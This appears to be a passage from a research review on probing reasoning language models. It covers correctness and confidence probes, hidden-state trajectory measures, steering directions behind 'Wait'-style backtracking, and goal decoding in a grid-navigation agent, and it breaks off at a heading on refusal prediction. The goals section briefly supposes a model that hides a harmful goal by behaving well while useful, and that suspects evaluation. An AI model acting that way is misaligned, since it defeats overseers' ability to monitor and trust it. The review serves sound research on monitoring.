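*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tried to limit this problem by drawing 750 easy and 750 hard questions from MATH. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe on the last layer predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 84% and 76% accuracy.

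Balancing the two groups doesn't remove difficulty as a confound. A probe that could only tell easy questions from hard ones would predict success on the easy ones and failure on the hard ones. At these success rates, it would be 76.5% accurate, with an AUROC of about 77%. The real probe was no more accurate than that, though it ranked the questions somewhat better. The results within each group are more informative. The AUROC was 77% on easy questions and 72% on hard ones after four tokens, and 84% and 76% after 32. Some of this performance could still reflect difficulty, since each group contains two difficulty levels and several areas of mathematics.

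The labels may also mix unfinished traces with wrong answers, because David capped the output at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Of the 1,500 traces, 566 reached the cap, and the reported success rates imply about 620 wrong answers. If most of the capped traces hadn't reached an answer, most of the failures were unfinished, and the probe was largely predicting whether a trace would be short.

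The probe became less accurate at longer prefixes, which David attributes to a selection effect. Traces for easy questions finish early, so those that remain after 256 tokens come mostly from hard questions and mostly fail. Comparisons of early and late readings should therefore use the same traces at both points. David also found that next-token entropy and prefix length together gave an AUROC of at most 59% after eight tokens. But all eight-token prefixes have the same length, so length could hardly have helped. The question's difficulty label would have been a more demanding baseline.

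David found an early signal of success, whereas Zhang and colleagues found in *Reasoning as State Transition* that readings from before the reasoning barely predicted success on difficult problems. These results may not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues' probe had to identify the correct answer, while David trained a probe on success itself. David's probe could therefore use any sign of difficulty, and a model can represent that a question is hard before it has begun to solve it.

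### How much of the trace is left?

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided each trace into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token was in from its hidden state. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The traces came from three small models answering about 25,000 mathematics questions, and the researchers left traces longer than 16,000 tokens out of the training data.

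| Model | Traces up to 16,000 tokens | Longer traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% |

The middle layer was the best on ordinary traces. At that layer, the Qwen3-4B probe missed by 1.1 parts on average, so it was often nearly right, but on long traces it missed by 2.0 parts.

The drop on long traces would be expected if the probes rely partly on the token's position. Token 15,000 always came in the last tenth of a trace in the training data, but it is only halfway through a 30,000-token trace. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues raise the same concern and don't treat the result as proof that the model tracks how much work remains.

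Comparing the probe with simple rules based on position gives an idea of how much it adds. One such rule divides the current position by the average trace length. On benchmark questions, the best probe for Qwen3-0.6B had an average error of 19.2 percentage points, against 22.7 for the best simple rule. On longer traces, the errors were 15.0 and 22.2, but that test had only 30 traces. In both tests, the probe figure is the best of six versions.

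Progress is also partly undetermined, because a model may continue the same text in different ways. If a model has written 2,000 tokens and might write either 2,000 or 3,000 more, its progress is either 50% or 40%. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this variation by generating eight continuations from each of 3,000 partial traces per model. The progress values deviated from their average by 2.7 points for Qwen3-4B and about 6 points for the other two models. The best version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to write its progress into the trace was off by 16 points on mathematics, so most of its error doesn't come from differences between continuations.

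### Token probabilities and the shape of the entropy curve

Other signals of confidence don't require access to hidden states. The simplest is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, used these probabilities to calculate the model's confidence at each reasoning step and compared it with whether the final answer was right. On 300 GSM8K questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

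The rise probably has more to do with selection than with growing overconfidence, because the questions changed along with the step, as they did with David's long prefixes. At the first step, all 300 confidences were between 0.802 and 0.818, and 63% of the answers were right, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Only longer solutions have an eighth step. If the model is right on about half of those, the ECE rises to about 0.31 even if its confidence stays the same.

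Zhao's main method measures how uncertain the model is about its answer. At each step, it generates five completions and calculates the entropy of their answers:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of completions with a given answer. The entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.67 if they split three to two, and 1.61 if all five differ. Solutions whose entropy never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next were right 68.8% of the time, and the others 46.8%. The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last didn't predict correctness at all (a rank correlation of −0.06).

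Easy questions may partly explain this contrast. If the model knows the answer from the start, the entropy is 0 throughout, so its total fall is zero, but the solution still counts as steady because the entropy never rises. Zhao controlled for rough measures of difficulty (the question's length, the solution's length and the agreement among three separate solutions). The odds of a right answer were still 2.4 times as high for steady solutions, compared with 2.5 times before the adjustment.

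The gap also appeared on the full GSM8K test set (93.2% against 81.7%) and on MATH-500 (63.7% against 30.4%). But the same model's overall accuracy was about 90% on the full GSM8K set and 63% on the random sample of 300. Chance can't explain such a large difference, so the calibration figures from the smaller sample need particular caution. In that sample, ranking solutions from shortest to longest worked about as well as ranking them by the steadiness of the curve, averaged over all possible cut-offs.

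### Stated confidence against a probe

A model can also state its confidence in words. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared such statements with a linear probe that read the hidden state between the end of the trace and the answer. They trained the probe on 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested it on four sets of factual questions, with ten traces for each question. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

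| Questions | Answers right | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across these sets and a second model, Ministral-3-8B, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence was much too high, especially on questions the model rarely answered correctly. The ratio makes the SimpleQA result look better than it is, because a probe that gave every answer zero confidence would have had an ECE of 0.066. On the other sets, the probe did much better than any such trivial rule. On EntityQuestions it also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 91% against 81% for stated confidence.

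But most of this ability comes from recognising which questions the model can answer. A model might get one question right in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A probe that scores every attempt at the first question 0.9 and every attempt at the second 0.1 would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 90%, but it couldn't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. When Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, their probe's AUROC was 65% for Qwen and 64% for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was hardly better than choosing the most common answer.

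This test separates knowledge about the question from knowledge about the answer, and neither of the two mathematics experiments with correctness probes included it. David had one trace per question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had several answers within each trace, but their AUROC pools answers to different questions, so part of it may reflect how difficult the questions were. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for their early-exit result, because a probe that responded only to the question would stop each trace at its first answer or not at all. Such a probe could still save tokens by stopping early on easy questions.

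Xi and colleagues also trained the model to state the probe's score as its confidence. They replaced the confidence stated in the model's own traces with that score, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited traces. The ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average elsewhere. Users can then get a usable confidence from the text alone, but a high number is not evidence that the model has checked that particular answer.

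### The path of the hidden states

All these probes read a hidden state at one point or a few, but one can also treat the hidden states of a whole trace as a path and measure its shape. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang and colleagues fed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct traces written by other models, and the quality of its readings came to resemble that of the model that wrote the trace. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 improved the readings even in a base model with no training in reasoning. The path therefore depends heavily on the text, and a measure of its shape may only reflect a simple property of the text, such as its length.

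Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, propose a measure called StALT that needs no labels or training. For token t and layer l, it uses the distance from the previous token's hidden state and the distance from the previous layer's:

a(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖, b(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖.

The second distance determines how much each layer counts, and the score averages the first distance over the trace:

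w(t, l) = exp b(t, l) / Σₖ exp b(t, k), StALT = average over t of Σₗ w(t, l) a(t, l).

StALT is large when the hidden state moves a lot from token to token in the layers that change it most. The weights grow exponentially with the size of a layer's change. A layer whose change is larger by 5 gets about 150 times the weight, so the score can depend almost entirely on a single layer.

In reasoning models, correct answers tended to have higher StALT scores, but they also tended to have shorter traces. The table compares StALT's AUROC with that of a plain token count.

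| Model | MATH-500: StALT, tokens | GSM8K: StALT, tokens | GPQA-Diamond: StALT, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78%, 78% | 82%, 82% | 60%, 59% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69%, 71% | 84%, 83% | 70%, 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74%, 70% | 81%, 83% | 72%, 68% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 72%, 74% | 68%, 77% | 56%, 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60%, 63% | 64%, 69% | 60%, 77% |

StALT was better in five of these fifteen comparisons and worse in eight. It still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 traces of similar length, so it measures more than length. It was less useful on knowledge questions in subjects such as history and law. The score also changes for reasons unrelated to correctness. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to the test problems, the model's accuracy rose slightly while StALT steadily fell. StALT's practical advantage is that it needs no labelled answers, but they compared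 it only with other methods that need none, so it is unknown whether it would add anything to a trained probe.

### Correcting a path for its length

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show how badly length can mislead. They measure the directness of a path as the distance between its ends divided by the distance travelled:

D = ‖h_T − h₀‖ / Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖.

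Directness is the distance between a path's ends divided by the distance travelled, so a straight path has a directness of 1. In a random walk, the distance travelled grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the distance between the ends grows only with the square root of that number. Directness is therefore about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400, even though the walk moves in the same way throughout. Models write longer traces for harder problems, so the paths for those problems will seem to wander more.

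The researchers compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. For each model and layer, they fitted a line predicting directness from the logarithm of the trace length, then correlated the residuals with difficulty. On competitive programming problems, this correction for length changed the reasoning models' median correlation between directness and difficulty from −0.73 to +0.41, meaning that harder problems tended to have more direct paths after the correction.

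| Problems | Reasoning models, corrected | Ordinary models, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logical satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones is clear only in programming. It appears within the first 10% of the trace and holds for right and wrong answers separately. Its size depends on the form of the correction for length, and two of the four corrections gave less stable results for directness. If the fitted line doesn't match the true relation between length and directness, some effect of length remains and can look like an effect of difficulty.

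A linear probe for difficulty showed no similar advantage for the reasoning models, so the path seems to contain something that such a probe misses, though it is unclear what. In the four R1-distilled models, the effect coincided with more frequent changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty in the text, but both measurements come from the same traces. Steering along the probe's difficulty direction didn't change the paths consistently. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore present their result as an association, and a monitor can't yet use directness to judge whether a particular answer is right.

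### A trace as a series of regimes

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, describe the path as movement under a few alternating sets of rules, which they call regimes. They take the hidden state at the end of each sentence and compress it to a short vector z with an encoder that places neighbouring sentences close together. If the trace is in regime s, the next vector is

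zₜ₊₁ = Aₛzₜ + bₛ + noise,

and a table of probabilities determines which regime follows which. An algorithm estimates the rules and the regimes together. The fit improved as the number of regimes rose from one to a handful, then levelled off. Shuffling the sentences removed the advantage over a single set of rules, so the model depends on the order of the reasoning.

The researchers fitted this model to four reasoning models and their base versions.

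| Model pair | Regimes in use, base → reasoning | Chance of staying in a regime | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.6 → 4.7 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.6 → 5.3 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.0 → 5.8 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.3 → 5.6 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

A staying probability of 0.8 gives an average run of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 sentences. Despite the paper's title, persistence rose clearly only for Llama, and somewhat for the 32-billion pair. Harrasse and colleagues therefore put more weight on the distance in the last column, which rose in every pair. But this measure largely repeats the other two. If staying in the same regime is the only transition more likely than under random switching, the distance equals the staying probability minus 1/K, where K is the number of regimes. This formula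 gives 0.45 and 0.60 for Qwen-14B, and its results are within 0.02 of the reported values for all four pairs.

The model can also help identify weak traces early, which a single reading of the final state can't do. Some regimes occur more often in traces that fail, so time spent in them is a warning sign. Harrasse and colleagues generated four partial traces up to a quarter of the token budget, scored them partly on this basis and continued only the best. They then made some fresh attempts and used a fixed rule to choose the final answer. This was more accurate than a majority vote among complete traces in 11 of 12 tests, and by 4.5 points on average over all 12. Many of the differences were within the spread between runs, and some accuracies were very low, such as 5.5% and 10.2% for Qwen-14B on MATH-500. Because the comparison was with voting, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from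 using the regimes and how much from dropping weak traces early. Scoring the same partial traces with an ordinary correctness probe would test that directly.

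## What happens inside a model when it backtracks?

When a model writes "Wait", the word may reflect new doubt about its work, or only a habit of style learned from training data that often had "Wait" at such points. In both cases the model computes the word's probability from its hidden state, so a link between the state and the word doesn't show which explanation is right. To tell them apart, researchers look for something else that changes along with the word, such as confidence in the answer, and test whether altering it makes the model backtrack more or less.

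### How models pick up the word

Models usually pick up the word "wait" from training data. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word in the outputs of 120 models and training checkpoints. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 models still used the word less than once in 20,000 tokens. Of 14 models that learned from written reasoning traces instead, 13 picked it up, and the median rate was 3.5 uses per thousand tokens.

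An inherited word can still carry information. To test this, Kou and colleagues gave models a series of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error, and checked whether a word such as "wait" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. They measured how well the word separated the two cases with

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that wrote such a word after 80% of errors and 30% of correct passages would have a d′ of 1.4. So would one with rates of 95% and 60%, although it would raise many more false alarms. Reinforcement learning changed OLMo-3 in both respects: its revision words separated errors from correct steps better, but they also appeared more readily when nothing was wrong.

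A model can also learn to write "wait" without learning where to use it. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's distilled model was trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B on about 1,000 of R1's traces. They looked at each "wait" that came before the sharpest rise in the probability of the correct answer. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many of these, but those in the distilled model were about four times as likely to precede a very large rise. s1.1-32B therefore seems to use the word more out of habit.

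Blocking particular words gives mixed results. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a method called NoWait, which suppresses words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", shortens traces while preserving or improving performance. When Hwang and colleagues blocked the words most typical of wrong answers, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the distilled model and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. However, the blocked words included "If" and "In", and the list for QwQ-32B didn't include "Wait". A model may also keep checking its work using words that aren't blocked.

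### Directions that cause backtracking

Steering changes the hidden state instead of the vocabulary. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues generated traces for 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the passages where a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or recalled a fact. For each behaviour, they averaged the hidden states over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over all the traces to get a direction. They then added this direction to the hidden states of three R1-distilled models, or subtracted it, as the models worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking direction made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The uncertainty direction had a similar effect on expressions of uncertainty.

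The two directions were moderately similar, which would make sense if doubt often comes before a change of approach. But Venhoff and colleagues took their averages partly from the backtracking passages, so the backtracking direction could include information about the word "Wait" and might work simply by making the model more likely to write it.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* by using earlier tokens. In the R1-distilled Llama-8B model, the most effective direction came from hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They also extracted a direction from the hidden states of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, run on the same traces. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

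The base model's direction made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that fine-tuning trained the reasoning model to use it. Together with the results on training data, this suggests that a model may learn words like "wait" from traces and attach them to a feature it already has, though it is unknown what that feature represents.

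The logit lens helps to check whether the direction simply promotes certain words. If uᵢ is the output layer's vector for token i, then adding a direction v to the final hidden state raises that token's score by uᵢ·v. Ward and colleagues averaged this product over all tokens containing "wait" or "but":

s(v) = average of uᵢ·v over those tokens.

For the base model's direction at layer 10, where steering worked best, this score was not significantly positive. Directions from later layers did promote the words but were less effective for steering. The control rules out a direct boost from layer 10 to the output but not an indirect one, because the logit lens skips the 22 layers in between, and these could turn the direction into a preference for "Wait" without the model actually reconsidering.

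Ward and colleagues measured success by counting words, which leaves the same doubt. Without steering, GPT-4o judged 63% of the sentences containing "wait" to be backtracking, compared with only 48% under strong steering. The researchers' own figure was higher, at about 83%, but some of the extra "waits" probably didn't introduce a change of course.

The direction also failed as a probe, because it was active throughout ordinary reasoning and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Adding noise to the hidden states produced some extra "waits", though far fewer than adding the direction did. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

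Features more closely tied to the word "wait" are easier to find but less informative. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the same distilled model with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. From its 32,768 features, they selected the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" just before the word appeared and the 50 that most lowered it. Adding one of the promoting features often produced strings such as "WaitWait". In the one example tested, the suppressing features had more varied effects, making the model start again, express ignorance or move to a conclusion. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) describes a progression through the layers of R1-style models that fits these results, from signals that monitor the reasoning in earlier layers to a rising probability of "Wait"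 in the last ones.

### Repeated proposals of the same answer

Doubt should matter most when a model has an answer and could stop reasoning. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, therefore studied what they call answer proposals. An answer proposal is a sentence that contains an answer the model could plausibly commit to, ending its reasoning within the next couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" counts, but "Maybe the answer is 12" and "Let me make sure 12 is correct" don't.

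The researchers collected about 9,400 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on three mathematics datasets and two sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model found the proposals, with a precision of about 89% against the researchers' labels.

| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Average proposals in those traces | Backtracking word after an earlier proposal | Backtracking word after the last proposal |
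|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 52.2% | 0.9% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 61.8% | 1.9% |

Most traces propose the same answer five to nine times and never propose another, so "Wait" after a proposal seldom leads to a different answer. This fits the finding that the forced answer rarely changes after the commitment boundary. The true number of proposals may be higher, because the language model used to identify them missed about a fifth of the hand-labelled proposals in mathematics.

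### Separate directions for confidence and commitment

After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues inserted a sentence in which the model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They took the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, as its stated confidence. They split the proposals at the median and calculated the difference between the mean hidden states of the two groups:

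v = (1/|M⁺|) Σ h(p) − (1/|M⁻|) Σ h(q).

The first sum runs over the high-confidence proposals p in M⁺, and the second over the low-confidence proposals q in M⁻, usually with 100 in each group. Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the inserted sentence, just before the model gives its rating. The researchers built a commitment direction the same way, with the last proposal of each trace in one group and the earlier proposals in the other, but used hidden states at the end of the proposal itself.

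They then added or subtracted each direction at a single token and measured the stated confidence and the probability that a backtracking word would immediately follow a proposal. In most cases the added vector was as long as a typical hidden state at that layer, which is a large change.

| Model and direction | Backtracking, direction subtracted | Backtracking, direction added | Stated confidence, direction subtracted | Stated confidence, direction added |
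|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, confidence | +0.36 | −0.22 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| Olmo 3, commitment | +0.26 | −0.30 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3, confidence | +0.42 | −0.22 | −3.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3, commitment | +0.40 | −0.24 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| R1-distilled, confidence | +0.40 | −0.34 | −5.2 | +0.9 |
| R1-distilled, commitment | +0.43 | −0.38 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The confidence direction changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, even though it came from a different task and a different token. The commitment direction largely failed to transfer the other way, moving stated confidence by less than a point. When added, its effect is closer to that of the confidence direction, mainly because many ratings were already near 9 and the confidence direction had little room to raise them. In each case, the table shows the best of five directions, each from a different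 dataset, and some of the others were much weaker. For Olmo 3, the confidence direction from GPQA-Diamond changed the probability of backtracking by only about 0.12 either way.

In the layers where the confidence direction worked best on backtracking, its cosine similarity with the commitment direction averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122. Two nearly perpendicular directions can still affect the same behaviour. For example, backtracking might become less likely when either of two perpendicular coordinates of the state rises, while stated confidence depends only on the first. Moving the state along the first coordinate would then change both backtracking and stated confidence, but moving it along the second would change only backtracking, which matches the one-way transfer in the experiment.

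Logit lens results for Olmo 3 suggest that the second coordinate, the commitment direction, is closer to the choice of the next word, while the confidence direction concerns the quality of the answer. Adding the confidence direction promoted words such as "flawless", and subtracting it promoted words such as "questionable". Adding the commitment direction promoted the beginning of the marker that ends the reasoning, and subtracting it promoted "However" and "But".

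Two controls support this reading. High-confidence proposals tend to come later in a trace, so the direction could have represented position instead of confidence. When the researchers chose high- and low-confidence proposals from similar positions, the new direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. They also built a third direction from proposals with a high or low probability of backtracking. It controlled backtracking better than the other two but hardly affected stated confidence, so the confidence direction doesn't just encode the next word.

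### The effect on the rest of the trace

Making a backtracking word less likely doesn't necessarily make the model stop reasoning. Cheng and colleagues took earlier proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word, and steered the last token towards confidence. This lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 48 to 71 percentage points, but raised the share of continuations that ended their reasoning within the next 128 tokens by only 10 to 26 points. Inserting a confidently worded proposal reduced the backtracking probability less but raised that share more, by 16 to 44 points. The written text therefore also influences the decision to stop, and the next word is an imperfect measure of commitment.

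Steering every later token had a larger effect. The table shows the average change after earlier proposals only, but the accuracy figures also include continuations from last proposals.

| Model | Confidence added: tokens, proposals, accuracy | Confidence subtracted: tokens, proposals, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −1,906, −6.2, −0.6 points | +3,472, +6.0, +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −618, −2.0, −0.6 points | +2,183, +4.9, −0.7 points |
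| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | −1,446, −4.4, 0.0 points | +1,877, +3.3, −1.2 points |

On average across the models, adding confidence removed 1,323 tokens and 4.2 proposals, while subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. Accuracy changed little, partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that left it almost unchanged. Subtracting confidence at twice the chosen strength lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 41 points.

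Accuracy also had little room to change because so few traces contain a second answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at wrong proposals to questions that the same model had answered correctly in some trace. After these proposals, Olmo 3 reached the right answer in 16% of continuations without steering and 11% with added confidence. After correct proposals to questions that the model sometimes got wrong, added confidence reduced the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer from 7% to 4%. The other two models changed less. Added confidence seems to make a model keep its current answer, whether or not that answer is right.

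Steering with the direction also shortens traces when the locations of the proposals aren't known in advance. Weak steering from the first token shortened traces by 8% to 20% and reduced average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Starting after 5,000 tokens shortened them by only 3% to 10%, but the change in accuracy was between −0.7 and +0.4 points.

### Stated confidence barely predicts when the model stops

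A model's stated confidence is only weakly related to whether it commits to a proposal and stops. If confidence normally determined when the model stops, it should be clearly higher at the last proposal than at earlier ones. The rank correlation between confidence and commitment was 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within individual traces. These are far below the values a perfect ranking would give, which are only about 0.59 and 0.57 because commitment is a yes-or-no outcome and most proposals aren't the last. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.13.

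Part of the correlation within traces may also come from each proposal's position in the trace. The proposal that counts as commitment is always the last one, so any gradual rise in confidence would produce a positive correlation, even if confidence had no influence on stopping.

A model's stated confidence therefore gives little indication of whether it will check again. Reading the confidence direction from the hidden state at the proposal worked better for two models, with correlations of 0.49 for Olmo 3 and 0.64 for Qwen3 on a test set with roughly equal numbers of last and earlier proposals. For the R1-distilled model, the correlation was zero, although steering with the same direction strongly changed its probability of backtracking. So steering can control a behaviour through a direction that doesn't normally determine it, which is the reverse of the usual problem with probes.

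Cheng and colleagues draw a similar distinction and don't claim that models naturally use the direction as strongly as steering does. They also found traces that ended in resignation, with the model writing that it had spent so long on the problem that it would go with its current answer. So high confidence may be enough to end a trace but doesn't seem necessary.

### Turning points and shifts in the probe

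Boppana and colleagues compared backtracking with internal confidence without steering the model. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label three kinds of turning point in each trace: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then separated the MMLU-Redux traces in which the attention probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout from the rest. R1's traces had 0.020 turning points per step when confidence was steadily high and 0.045 otherwise. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

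Turning points are thus about half as frequent when the model seems sure throughout. Steadily confident R1 traces still contain two per hundred steps on average, so the paper's claim in its abstract that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence is stronger than this rate supports. Most were reconsiderations, the mildest kind. Explicit backtracking was rarer in all traces, at 0.001 and 0.003 per step for R1.

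Question difficulty could explain some of this difference, because easy questions tend to produce steady confidence and give the model less to correct. Comparing several traces of the same question would help separate the two explanations. The steering results avoid this problem because Cheng and colleagues changed the confidence direction but kept the question and earlier text the same. Together, the two experiments make a reasonable case that over a whole trace, lower internal confidence goes with more backtracking and can cause it.

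The link is much less clear at individual steps. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and looked for turning points within ten steps. In R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in windows without one, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. Turning points hardly predicted later shifts on either dataset. For GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux, 59% of windows after a shift contained a reconsideration, compared with 35% of other windows, but on GPQA-Diamond the pattern reversed. Changing the window length or the threshold for a shift also changed the results.

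A ten-step window is an imprecise test because, at 0.045 turning points per step, 37% of such windows would contain at least one by chance if turning points were spread evenly. The probe also tracks only which of four options the model favours. A model might find and correct a slip in its algebra while favouring the same option throughout, so a turning point without a shift isn't necessarily a habit of style. The 8-to-13-token lead in Ward and colleagues' experiment doesn't show when a particular reversal began, because it is an average over many passages and the direction is active in much of the other text. A high rate of turning points is some evidence that a model was unsure during a trace, but none of these methods can reliably show whether a particular "Wait" marks a change of mind.

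## Can goals and unstated beliefs be followed over a long run?

A researcher can check a probe that predicts a model's answer by waiting for the model to answer. Probes for goals have no similar check, because nobody agrees on the right label for a model's goal. Researchers can infer the goal from behaviour, but a model that fails to reach a goal may still have it and only lack the ability, and a model with a harmful goal may behave well for as long as that is useful. They can instead take the goal from the prompt, but then the probe may only detect that the prompt mentioned it.

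A probe meant to detect a goal can also end up detecting the topic of the text. For example, if an agent has to find a cheap flight, a probe for this goal might respond to any passage about fares, even one where the agent has switched to looking for the fastest flight. A convincing test would need texts on the same topic written in pursuit of different goals. Unstated beliefs, such as a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated, are hard to read for the same reasons.

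### A goal square on a map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used a task with an easily defined goal. They gave gpt-oss-20b a text map of a grid, 7 to 15 cells wide, showing walls, the agent's position and a goal square. The model chose one move at a time. The researchers recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt and again after the model's reasoning, just before it gave its move. A probe predicted what a cell contained from a hidden state and the cell's coordinates. They ran the probe on every cell to produce a map of the grid as decoded from that hidden state.

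A small neural network identified up to 76% of the cells correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The network recognised 83% to 99% of goal cells, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. Its best guess for the goal was less than two steps from the true position on average, even on the largest grids.

After the reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to read. Another probe predicted up to ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, against 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, the hidden states from before the reasoning gave better predictions, but the probe got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of the 300 test runs, or about 22.

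Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the map and the longer plan to the next move. But the map may still be available at the grid's tokens, where the model can attend to it, and be missing only from the few tokens that the probe reads. The gain for the next move is also less impressive than it looks, because by then the model has usually settled on its move in the written trace.

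The decoded maps might help to show whether a wrong move came from a faulty picture of the world or from a missing goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, and Arghal and colleagues attribute many of these to a faulty internal map. However, on an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even a map with random errors would make many wrong moves look right.

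Behaviour alone can also be misleading. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. This could reflect a second goal or a habit learned from texts about games, where keys are usually worth having.

The researchers also patched in hidden states from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only when the patch was applied at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer over the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so this result gives little evidence of where the model represents the goal.

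The experiment also can't show whether a goal lasts. The prompt restated the goal before every move, and the researchers set the model to low reasoning effort because it often failed to finish on difficult grids.

### Predicting whether a model will refuse

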